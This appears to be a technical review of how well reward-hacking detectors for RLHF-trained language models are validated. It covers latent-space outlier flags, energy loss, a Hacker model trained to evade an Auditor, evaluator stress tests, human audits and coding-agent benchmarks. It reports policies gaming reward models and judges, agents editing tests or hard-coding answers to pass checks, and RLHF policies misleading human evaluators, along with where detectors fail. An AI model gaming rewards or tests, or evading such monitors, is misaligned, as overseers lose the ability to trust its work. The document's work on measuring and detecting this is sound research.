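In the energy-loss study, the label "Invalid" means that GPT-4 is quite uncertain. The plots divide the policy's outputs into only two groups, normal and hacked, so the number of false positives could depend on how uncertain cases are handled. Counting them as normal makes every flag on one of them a false positive, while dropping them removes the hardest cases from the evaluation.

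GPT-4 does not see the baseline output, so it cannot apply the baseline rule when it labels answers. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about soil for cacti correctly covers drainage, nutrients and acidity, then drifts into advice on moving a succulent outdoors. Miao and colleagues class it as an exploit because it is too verbose. If the SFT model had recommended heavy clay, this answer would still be a clear improvement, and flagging it would be a false positive under the baseline rule.

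GPT-4 is not given the proxy reward either, so it would label a rambling answer "Yes" even if the proxy scored it poorly and the answer exploited nothing. The labels identify three kinds of bad answer, which is a reasonable approximation of exploitation when the policy has just trained against a reward model that scores such answers highly.

Other kinds of exploits get the label "No". For instance, the AlpacaFarm policy's invented history of "Berlinium" stays on topic and isn't a refusal, so GPT-4 would probably label it "No" unless it found the text repetitive. Flattery and confident errors could also get a "No". A flag that correctly catches such an answer would count as a false positive under these labels.

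These errors push the measured share of wrong flags in opposite directions. Suppose a flag marks 100 outputs, of which 60 are exploits that fit the criteria, 25 are exploits that don't, and 15 are improvements. GPT-4 calls ten of the improvements redundant because they are long. Under its labels, 30 flags would count as wrong (25 on exploits outside the criteria and five on improvements), but only 15 actually are. If a policy produced more long improvements and fewer exploits outside the criteria, the labels could instead undercount the wrong flags.

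To address doubts about GPT-4's labels, Miao and colleagues had two human annotators apply similar criteria to 200 cases per task. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue cases. This supports how GPT-4 applied the criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria themselves are right.

### Evidence in the form of plots

The 2024 study covered sixteen datasets with one policy model. The 2025 InfoRM study covered fifteen datasets with each of four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of the 60 combinations, it shows a two-dimensional map of the latent space and a histogram of Mahalanobis distances. Both plots use a separate colour for the outputs that GPT-4 labelled as exploits. These exploits lie away from the SFT outputs, while the other policy outputs mostly overlap with the SFT outputs. The energy-loss study has similar histograms for four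 models and four datasets.

This is good evidence that the pattern is general, at least among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it does not provide an error rate. The maps use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve larger distances, so the size of a gap on the map is a poor guide to its size in the latent space. The histograms are more informative because they show the quantity the flag uses.

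Even a histogram with two clearly separate peaks can hide many false positives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are exploits, and the threshold flags all of them along with 5% of the other 950. That 5% would look like a negligible tail on the plot, but it would contain about 48 outputs, so nearly half of all flags would be wrong.

The appendices to the 2025 InfoRM paper add plots, proofs, training settings and examples, but they don't report the flag's precision, recall or false positive rate. The energy-loss paper reports agreement rates for its labels but no error rates for energy loss as a flag. Every output in these plots already has a label and either a distance or an energy loss, so calculating the rates would have required only counting.

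In one experiment, Miao and colleagues reduced the share of harmlessness prompts, which are more prone to exploits, from a half to a third. They could have used this experiment to test the flag at a lower prevalence of exploits, but they reported only win rates. These showed that InfoRM still trained better policies than the alternatives, but not whether its flags had become less precise.

Results from whole training runs provide some further support. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, broadly in line with the fall in GPT-4 win rates. Stopping a run when MOP rose gave a better policy than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. The flag is evidently useful for deciding when to stop, but such a rule can work even if many individual flags are wrong, as long as the total rises at about the right time.

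### Flags that validate one another

With simple instructions, GPT-4 could not precisely identify exploits in summaries, so in the energy-loss study Miao and colleagues used InfoRM's outliers as the reference labels for summarisation. The summarisation plots therefore show that summaries with high energy loss tend to be InfoRM outliers, but the two flags could make the same mistakes. Both measure departure from the SFT model, so both may flag a good summary that is unlike anything the SFT model wrote.

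In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 100 are exploits. InfoRM marks 80 of the exploits and 60 unusual but good summaries. A flag based on energy loss marks 70 exploits and 50 good summaries. InfoRM also marks 65 of those 70 exploits and 40 of those 50 good summaries.

| Standard for the energy-loss flag | Flags that count as correct | Flags that count as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
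| True status | 70 | 50 | 42% |
| InfoRM outliers | 105 | 15 | 13% |

The circular standard hides most of the errors because it counts 40 shared false positives as successes. The five exploits that InfoRM missed would also count as false positives, but this effect is small by comparison.

The human check again addresses this objection, since the annotators agreed with InfoRM on 95% of the 200 summaries. This agreement rate comes closer to testing a flag than the plots do, because InfoRM's outliers are both the flag and the label here.

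Both 2025 papers also used InfoRM's outliers to compare training methods. To save money, they judged several rival reward models by how many outliers their policies produced in InfoRM's latent space, without having GPT-4 label the outputs. A rival that led to good but unusual answers would have looked worse than it was.

The link between outliers and exploits also depends on the bottleneck. When Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis in an ordinary reward model's latent space, the outputs were more scattered and the outliers did not reliably mark exploits. They explain, plausibly, that an ordinary latent space retains irrelevant details, so an answer can be unusual there for harmless reasons. A developer therefore cannot simply apply the Mahalanobis test to an existing proxy, because being unlike SFT outputs is not in itself a sign of an exploit. The flag's precision depends on how much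 irrelevant information the bottleneck removes, which could vary with the preference data and the strength of the compression.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues train a detector on examples of exploits instead of relying on distance from SFT outputs. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high proxy rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor, a small network that takes the proxy's internal representation as input, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers. Their genuine examples are the preferred responses in the preference data, checked against a metric for each task.

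Finding reliable examples of exploits is harder. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Hacker's high-reward outputs are not exploits, and that treating them all as exploits would add label noise. They therefore filter the Hacker's outputs with a score built from two quantities. Let $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h_y$ be the proxy's representations of the preferred response, the rejected response and the Hacker's response to the same prompt, and let $r_w$, $r_l$ and $r_y$ be their rewards. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the quantities are

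$$C = \cos\big(h_w - h_l,\; h_y - h_l\big), \qquad G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r_y - r_w}{|r_w - r_l|}\right)$$

$C$ is close to 1 when the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred response does. $G$ measures how far the reward of the Hacker's response exceeds that of the preferred response. The filter selects responses with high $S = (1-C)\,G$.

If the preferred, rejected and Hacker responses have rewards of 2, 0 and 3, then $G$ is 0.5. With $C = 0.9$ the score is 0.05, so the Hacker response is probably not an exploit by this measure. With $C = 0.1$ the score is 0.45. But an answer can earn a higher reward than the preferred response in a way that the preference pair does not illustrate. Suppose the preferred answer to the Git question gives one correct command and the rejected answer gives a wrong one. The three-command answer earns a higher reward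 partly by covering cases that neither mentions, so it could have a low $C$ and enter the Auditor's training data as an exploit.

Beigi and colleagues tested the filter by training Auditors on different sets of exploit examples. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give. They also built a harder test in which the genuine responses had low values of $C$ and the exploits had high values.

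| Exploit examples used in training | Ordinary test | Test with misleading $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| All Hacker outputs | 0.74 | – |
| Filtered by $1-C$ only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Filtered by $G$ only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Filtered by $S$ | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Verified with task metrics | 0.80 | – |

The improvement from 0.74 to 0.82 suggests that label noise from harmless Hacker outputs was a problem. Of all the tests in these studies, the harder test comes closest to testing a flag on good but unusual answers. The score fell only slightly, to 0.79, which suggests that the Auditor does not simply penalise responses that depart from the preference pair. However, AUC combines missed exploits and false positives in a single figure.

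Beigi and colleagues also report error rates, which makes their evaluation more useful than the plots for the other two flags. Across sycophancy, length and coding tasks, the false positive rates were 4.4–6.8% and the false negative rates were 5.2–8.6%. It is unclear which of these measures how often the Auditor wrongly flagged genuine responses, because the paper calls genuine responses the positive examples when it describes the Auditor's training. Either way, the rate was between about 4% and 9%.

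These rates don't fit the AUC of 0.82. A detector that catches a share $R$ of exploits at a false positive rate of $F$ has an AUC of at least $R(1-F)$, and the reported rates imply at least 0.85 for sycophancy and 0.89 for both length and coding. The rates and the AUC must therefore come from different responses or different versions of the Auditor. If the scores of exploits and non-exploits were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 would misclassify about 26% of each group at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The false positive rate on the harder set of responses could be several times the reported one.

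The choice of genuine responses may also make the task easier. On the 1,000 high-reward responses that Beigi and colleagues also gave to GPT-4, the Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, a wider gap than GPT-4's. But the genuine responses came from the same pool of preferred answers as the Auditor's training examples, and the exploits presumably came from the Hacker, so the Auditor could partly have learned to recognise the Hacker's writing. A developer needs to know how often the Auditor flags improvements written by the policy. Those may resemble the Hacker's text more than the preference data, since the policy and the Hacker start from the same SFT model.

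Besides wrongly flagging good answers, the Auditor's adjustment can change how they rank against each other. On the sycophancy task, the ranking of genuine responses by proxy reward had a correlation of only 0.58 with their ranking after the adjustment. The adjustment therefore changed which good answers training favoured, even when it left most of their reward intact.

The Auditor also depends on being trained on similar exploits. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75–0.77. When either the training or the test task was coding, the AUC fell to 0.55–0.62, little better than chance.

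## Validation with human annotators and small audits

Human labels are expensive, so validation studies that use them are small, and chance can shift their results by many percentage points. The most detailed one tests a method called the Evaluator Stress Test on 1,200 pairs of responses. Other studies use people only to check a few hundred labels from an AI judge or another flag.

### How the Evaluator Stress Test works

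The Evaluator Stress Test is a sensitivity test for policies that train against a judge, here a language model that scores answers. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, by Akter, Shihab and Sharma, describes two ways of rewriting an answer $y$ before the judge $J$ scores it again. Format perturbations $T_{\text{fmt}}$ turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or change other layout, while preserving the meaning and keeping the length within 5%. Content perturbations $T_{\text{cnt}}$ paraphrase the text or extract its key information, but leave the layout alone. The test makes five rewrites of each kind and computes the average loss of score:

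$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(y) - J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(y) - J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))\big]$$

The test statistic is the share of the total loss that comes from layout, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

The test flags an answer if $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary loses 0.08 points when its layout changes and 0.15 when its wording changes. Its $G$ is 0.35, so the test doesn't flag it.

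Akter and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on examples that people had labelled, so the test is not wholly label-free. Their protocol requires 100 human-checked samples at the start of a run and recalibrates the threshold every 20 checkpoints. They also tried a threshold that needs no labels, the 90th percentile of recent $G$ values, and F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.726. But when the distribution of $G$ is stable, this rule flags about a tenth of outputs even if none is an exploit.

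Some good answers will have a high $G$. Both kinds of rewrite must pass an automatic check that they preserve meaning, so a consistent judge should barely change its score for either. If a good answer loses 0.03 points from a new layout and 0.01 from new wording, $G$ is 0.75 and the test flags it, although both losses are trivial. $G$ can also fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1 when a rewrite raises the score. In the paper's example of an exploit, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.63. With losses of 0.10 and −0.12, $G$ would be −5 and the test would miss an answer whose score depends on its layout.

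The paper also has a theorem linking a high $G$ to overrating. If $G$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the judge should overrate the answer by at least

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\text{cnt}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$, at most 0.15, allows for rewrites that change the answer's true quality. (A further term allows for mistakes by the automatic check.) At a threshold of 0.6 the limit is $1.5\,\Delta_{\text{cnt}} - 0.15$. This is negative for the exploit example, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

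The proof also assumes that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted answer, which the theorem doesn't state. Suppose an answer deserves 8 points with or without headings, and the judge gives it 8 with them and 7 without. If paraphrasing lowers the score by 0.2 points, $G$ is 0.83 and the theorem implies that the judge overrates the answer by at least 0.15. But the original score of 8 was correct, so the flag is a false positive.

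The published error rates are for a larger detector that combines the stress test with a check on reasoning and a tracker of the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. A developer needs new human scores to update this correlation, although Akter and colleagues write that monitoring needs no new human labels after calibration. When they removed the stress test, precision fell from 71.7% to 68.1% and recall from 75.2% to 70.8%, so most of the detector's performance doesn't depend on that test.

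### Results on 1,200 response pairs

Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on summarisation, instruction following, refusal of unsafe requests, and long answers with citations. The two model sizes, four tasks, two training methods and two judges (GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B) made 32 conditions. Three raters labelled 300 response pairs per task, and at least two had to agree.

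The reported prevalence of exploits was 17.1%. The detector had a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and a false positive rate of 6.2%. It caught about 161 of 205 exploits and also flagged about 56 of the 995 other pairs. About a quarter of its roughly 217 flags were therefore wrong (95% interval: 20% to 32%).

The paper's tables are not fully consistent. The main results table gives overall precision and recall identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. An overall figure is a weighted average of the rows, so it cannot equal the best row when every other row is lower. The eight rows average 72.0% precision and 75.6% recall, and they match the appendix's figures for just the smaller model trained with DPO. All 32 conditions average 72.7% and 76.1%, and several other tables give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%.

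These discrepancies hardly affect the main result, since the share of wrong flags is between 26% and 28% whichever figures are right, but they make the finer comparisons less trustworthy. For example, the paper reports a recall of 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 78.6% at 0.6, but raising a threshold on the same data can't increase recall. Each condition also has only about 38 pairs, of which six or seven are exploits, so chance could explain most of the differences between conditions.

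False positives were more common when the automatic check was less confident that a rewrite had preserved the meaning:

| Confidence in the rewrites | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |
| Medium | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Low | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Low, with human spot checks | 76.8% | 76.8% | 4.2% |

When format rewrites failed the check altogether, the false positive rate was 18.3%. This is expected because a rewrite that damages the answer should lower its score, which the test then wrongly flags as an exploit. Failures were concentrated in heavily compressed summaries of long texts, where small changes in wording can lose information.

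The precision in the low-confidence row may be too high. Given that row's recall and false positive rate, a precision of 68.2% requires a prevalence of about 28%. At a prevalence of 17.1%, precision would be about 53%, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong. Prevalence could differ between rows if they describe separate groups of outputs, but the paper also presents the same figures as the effect of stricter or looser checks, in which case prevalence should stay the same.

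The full detector had an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.687 for disagreement in a reward model ensemble and 0.534 for a length rule. F1 doesn't show the share of flags that were wrong, but the appendix lists a precision of 52.1% for the length rule, so 48% of its flags were wrong. The appendix has no row for reward model disagreement, but it lists "judge ensembling" with the same F1 and a precision of 67.3%. If this is the same baseline, about 33% of its flags were wrong, compared with about 28% for the full detector. With a little over 200 flags each, that five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

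The stress test is designed for format exploits, and it misses most others. Akter and colleagues built sets of 150 confident falsehoods, 150 sycophantic answers and 150 fabricated citations. The stress test alone caught 12% to 18% of them, while the correlation tracker caught 67% to 71%.

### Whether "not gaming" means a real improvement

The raters labelled outputs as gaming or not gaming. Besides improvements, "not gaming" would include dull answers that score no better than the SFT model's and mistaken answers that exploit nothing. The 56 wrong flags could therefore have fallen mostly on improvements, which would be damaging, or mostly on ordinary answers that the policy could lose without much harm.

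The label can also conflict with the baseline rule in the other direction. In the paper's example of format exploitation, the judge's score was 8.2 out of 10 and the human score was 5.1. If people had given the baseline output a 4, the answer would still be an improvement, and a flag on it would be a false positive under the baseline rule. The raters worked with pairs of responses, so a future study could report how often raters preferred a flagged output to the SFT model's output.

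In a more relevant test, Akter and colleagues ran the detector on outputs with real gains in content quality, and it flagged 3.2% of them. This is encouraging and lower than the overall false positive rate, but gains in content are the easiest kind for this method to recognise. They describe instruction following as harder because a policy that adds useful headings may really be improving. The Git answer with headings for each case is such an improvement.

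Games and simulated robots provide more direct evidence. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studied these environments before the language-model work. Five experts first agreed on the true objective of each environment, which gave the labels a clearer basis. In the later paper, Akter and colleagues reviewed 50 false positives from these environments and found that 42% (95% interval 29% to 56%) were new but legitimate strategies. For example, trying backward movement set off a detector of unusual behaviour but eventually made one simulated runner 12% more energy-efficient. Language models may differ, but the result supports the concern that flags on unusual behaviour fall disproportionately on useful discoveries.

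Using the detector during language-model training raised the human win rate from 52.1% to 60.4%. Most of this gain came from penalising format and switching judges. Filtering out flagged samples added little, since the win rate was still 60.0% without that step.

### The 200-case audits

In the human audit for their energy-loss paper, Miao and colleagues had two experts in alignment research judge 200 dialogue cases and 200 summaries, all drawn at random. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue cases and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. When they disagreed with each other, they reassessed the case until they reached a consensus. For summaries, the signs of an exploit were a lack of conciseness, irrelevant information, and mere repetition of the original text.

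The Wilson interval shows how much these percentages could vary by chance. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval stays between 0% and 100% and works reasonably well for small samples and extreme proportions, unlike the simpler "plus or minus" margin. It runs from 94.3% to 98.9% for the dialogue audit and from 91.0% to 97.3% for the summarisation audit, so agreement was high even at the low end of each interval.

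High agreement does not establish high precision, because most of the agreement may come from ordinary outputs that nobody would call exploits. InfoRM's outliers are themselves a flag, so precision and recall matter most in the summarisation audit. All three hypothetical results below have 190 agreements in 200 cases:

| Exploits according to people | Outputs flagged | Wrong flags | Exploits missed | Share of flags that are wrong | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
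|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25% | 75% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 0% | 0 |

A flag that never fires would agree with people 95% of the time if 5% of outputs were exploits. Miao and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 cases were exploits, so the audit can't show whether the flag is very precise or mediocre. Publishing the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would have shown which.

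Cohen's kappa, in the last column, partly corrects for this problem. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept the same overall rate of exploit labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The three raters in the Evaluator Stress Test study had a multi-rater kappa of about 0.8. If each rater called about 17.1% of outputs exploits, any two agreed on about 94% of outputs, but when one called an output an exploit, another agreed only about 83% of the time. Even if the detector were as good as one of these raters, about one in six of its flags would appear wrong when scored against another. Some of its apparent false positives are therefore probably disputed cases.

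Current audits still report agreement in this form. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agree on 94% of labels, and that their averaged label agrees with people on 92% of audited examples. These figures support the judges' general reliability, but a flag's precision depends on how the judges label the flagged outputs.

A random sample of all outputs is an inefficient way to measure precision. If a flag marks 5% of outputs, 200 random cases contain only about ten flagged ones. If seven of these ten flags are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for precision runs from 40% to 89%.

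### An audit of 50 flagged outputs

An auditor can estimate the share of wrong flags by sampling from the flagged outputs. Suppose reviewers compare 50 flagged outputs with the SFT model's answers and find that 13 are real improvements. The measured share of wrong flags is then 26%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 16% to 40%.

The audit makes it very unlikely that most flags are wrong, which is useful for some decisions, but it is too imprecise to show whether one flag in six is wrong or two in five. Narrowing the margin to about 5 percentage points would take roughly 300 reviews. Even if reviewers found no improvements among 50 flagged answers, the upper limit on the share of wrong flags would still be about 7%.

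Comparing flags takes even more data. If a second flag had 20 wrong flags out of 50, the difference of 14 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the audit couldn't show which flag was better. If the two flags often mark the same outputs, an auditor can reduce this margin by scoring both flags on one set of human-labeled outputs.

The interval assumes that the reviewed outputs are independent. Fifty outputs from ten prompts provide less information than fifty from separate prompts, because a flag that is wrong about one answer to a prompt will often be wrong about similar answers. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged outputs mixed, without knowing which is which, because someone who knows an answer was flagged may look harder for faults.

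### What flagged outputs alone cannot show

Reviewing only flagged outputs gives precision but not recall or the false positive rate, which also depend on the unflagged outputs. If the auditor calculated these rates from the 50 reviewed cases alone, both would be 100%, because every exploit and every improvement in the sample is flagged.

Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It occurs when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive, then estimate the screening test's accuracy only from patients who got the definitive test. A stratified sample avoids the problem by including both positives and negatives and weighting each group by its actual size.

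Suppose a flag marks 500 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check 50 flagged outputs, with the same result as before, and 50 unflagged outputs, one of which is an exploit. For simplicity, every output that isn't an exploit counts as good.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Exploits found in the sample | 37 | 1 |
| Estimated exploits in the whole group | 370 | 190 |
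| Estimated good outputs in the whole group | 130 | 9,310 |

The estimated recall is 370 out of 560, or 66%, and the estimated false positive rate is 130 out of 9,440, or 1.4%. Without the weights, the sample would badly overestimate both, giving a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 21%.

This design estimates the false positive rate fairly precisely because nearly all unflagged outputs are good. Its recall estimate is imprecise because each exploit found in the unflagged sample represents 190 among all unflagged outputs. Finding one exploit in a sample of 50 gives an interval of 0.4% to 10.5% for the exploit rate, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 27% to 92%. Finding ten exploits in 500 unflagged outputs would narrow the recall range to about 52% to 78%.

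Auditors can save some of this work by reviewing more outputs with suspicion scores just below the threshold. If 180 of the 190 missed exploits were among the 1,000 outputs nearest the threshold, a sample of 500, divided well between those outputs and the rest, would roughly halve the uncertainty about the number missed. The benefit would be small if the missed exploits were spread evenly. An even spread is likely for exploits the flag can't detect, such as the fabricated citations that were rarely caught in the stress test, so an audit should always include some outputs with low scores.

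### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

An AI judge can label every flagged output cheaply, and people can measure its error on a random sample of them. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the AI judge calls flagged output $i$ a non-exploit and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the human label in the same form. With $N$ flagged outputs and $n$ human labels, the combined estimate of the false discovery proportion is

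$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j)$$

The first term is the AI judge's answer, and the second is the average correction from the human sample. Statisticians call a recent general form of this method prediction-powered inference.

For example, an AI judge labels 18% of 2,000 flagged outputs as non-exploits. People review a random 200 of them and find 52 non-exploits. The judge labels only 35 of the same 200 as non-exploits, because it misses 22 of the 52 and wrongly includes five exploits. It therefore undercounts by 17 out of 200, or 8.5 percentage points, and adding this to the 18% gives a combined estimate of 26.5%. The margin of error is about 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 from the human labels alone. Reducing it that much with human labels alone would take about 70 more reviews.

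This method stays accurate on average even if the judge shares the flag's biases, because the human sample comes from the flagged outputs. But how much human labeling it saves depends on how good the judge is. In this example, if the judge and people disagreed on more than about a fifth of cases, the judge's labels would increase the margin of error unless the auditor gave them less weight.

### When reviewers are wrong

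The calculations so far treat careful human labels as correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can make people worse at judging a policy's outputs. They gave 35 freelance evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. Groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers about the passages.

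Wen and colleagues found that people approved more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% for one version of the question-answering policy, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. They call a wrong output that a person approves a "false positive". On questions that both the original and trained policies answered wrongly, the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

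This would distort an audit just as an AI judge would if it accepted more wrong answers as training progressed. A flag that marked only wrong answers would appear wrong 41% of the time on the original policy's outputs and 65% of the time on the trained policy's.

For *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reran one experiment. They attribute a significant part of the original findings to major bugs. In the question-answering task, the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model received no passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

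Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model, and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the model and prompts as well as the missing text. They did not repeat the human study, and they reran only the question-answering experiment with a general reward model.

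Wen and colleagues reply that they left the passage out deliberately, to imitate reviewers who don't have time to read a long document. They also note that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that they never rewarded the policy for deceiving people. This is a reasonable defence of studying flawed supervision, but the paper presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, and removing the information needed for most answers is much worse than the ordinary flaws in supervision. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that normal RLHF teaches policies to mislead people.

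Whatever caused the policy's behaviour, evaluators with three minutes per answer approved far more of its wrong answers than of the original model's. This matters for auditing because exploit flags are meant for policies that have learned from a flawed reward, so an auditor can't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on flagged outputs as on ordinary ones. The evaluators were also inaccurate on the original model's answers, with an error rate above 40% on questions with two possible answers.

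Asking reviewers to explain their labels is not a reliable safeguard against errors, because people can write fluent reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Wu gives a Wilson interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the trials were not independent. Each person contributed four swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Those pairs may have been closer in quality than an exploit and its baseline, so these rates may not carry over to exploit audits.

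On a limited budget, a few careful reviews can be better than many quick ones. If the true share of wrong flags is 26%, 50 error-free reviews give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Two hundred quick reviews with a 25% error rate give a margin of about 13 points after the Rogan–Gladen correction, even if the auditor knows that error rate exactly.

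## Validation on coding tasks where exploits can be checked

Coding tasks provide firmer reference labels than dialogue or summaries because whether a program works is largely a matter of fact. Researchers can run it on hidden tests and read the code to see whether it computes answers or only recognises the inputs in the visible tests. A confident explanation may sway a human reviewer or an AI judge, but it does not affect test results. Researchers still disagree, however, about which behaviour counts as an exploit.

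These studies provide only partial evidence about label-free flags. Their detectors read an agent's code, transcript or activations, and none of the studies tests ensemble disagreement, latent-space outliers or energy loss. Researchers also trained several of the detectors on labelled exploits. The closest match to a label-free flag is a language model prompted without examples.

### Why honest solutions fail hidden tests

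In *EvilGenie*, coding agents attempt 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent works in a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit any of these. The researchers hold back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

The researchers compared three kinds of detector on the work of the commercial agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A hidden-test check flags code that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. A file check flags any change to the tests or the test script. An AI judge reads the problem and the submitted code. People reviewed every flagged case, but the researchers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions and assumed the rest were clean. The counts of wrong flags are therefore reliable, but verification bias makes the recall figures unreliable.

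The hidden tests flagged 14 solutions. Seven were exploits. Four were honest attempts, three that used a correct method that was too slow and one that missed an unusual case. The other three were heuristic solutions, which rely on a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones. The share of wrong flags is 29% if heuristic solutions count as exploits and 50% if they don't.

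Five of the seven exploits came from nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject valid answers or contradict the instructions. On the other 145 problems, the hidden tests flagged two exploits, three heuristic solutions and four honest ones, so 44% of the flags were wrong if heuristic solutions count as exploits, and 78% if they don't. The four honest solutions each failed just one hidden test. Requiring two failures would have cleared them, but it could also miss exploits, because agents often combine hard-coded answers with a general method that passes many of the hidden tests.

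The file check flagged six of Gemini's solutions, and the code was correct in all six. In five cases Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests, probably because its training had taught it to clean up its own files. The researchers class this as misaligned but not as reward hacking. In the sixth case Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, which they count as reward hacking even though the submitted code also passes the original tests.

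GPT-5 was a better detector. It flagged 12 of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Its false positive rate was only 1%, but three of the 12 flags were wrong (25%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 53%). In two of those three cases, the code computed the right answer and then special-cased the number of decimal places the tests required. A reviewer could reasonably have classed either submission as an exploit or as legitimate.

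Detectors seem to raise more false alarms on more complex tasks. *EvilGenie* cites an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. METR's detector had a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. If those rates apply to the same runs, it flagged 15 exploits and about 35 clean runs, so about 70% of its flags were wrong.

### False positive rates across models and datasets

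The test set in *RH-Detect* is much larger, with 5,021 items from six of the benchmark's eleven datasets. Six language models, most of them small or inexpensive, estimated the probability of reward hacking in each item without being given any examples. An estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag.

False positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The table adds each model's recall, calculated from its accuracy and false positive rate. It also gives the share of flags that are wrong in the test set, where about 51% of items are exploits, and the share expected if 2% were exploits.

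| Model | False positive rate | Recall | Wrong flags in the test set | Wrong flags at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 89% | 2% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 90% | 4% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 79% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 86% | 7% | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets only) | 9.4% | 93% | 9% | 83% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 85% | 28% | 95% |

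Even the best model's flags would mostly be wrong when exploits are rare. GPT-5 Nano's result is partly due to poor calibration, since it gives many harmless answers fairly high scores. A higher threshold would reduce its false positives but also lower its recall somewhat.

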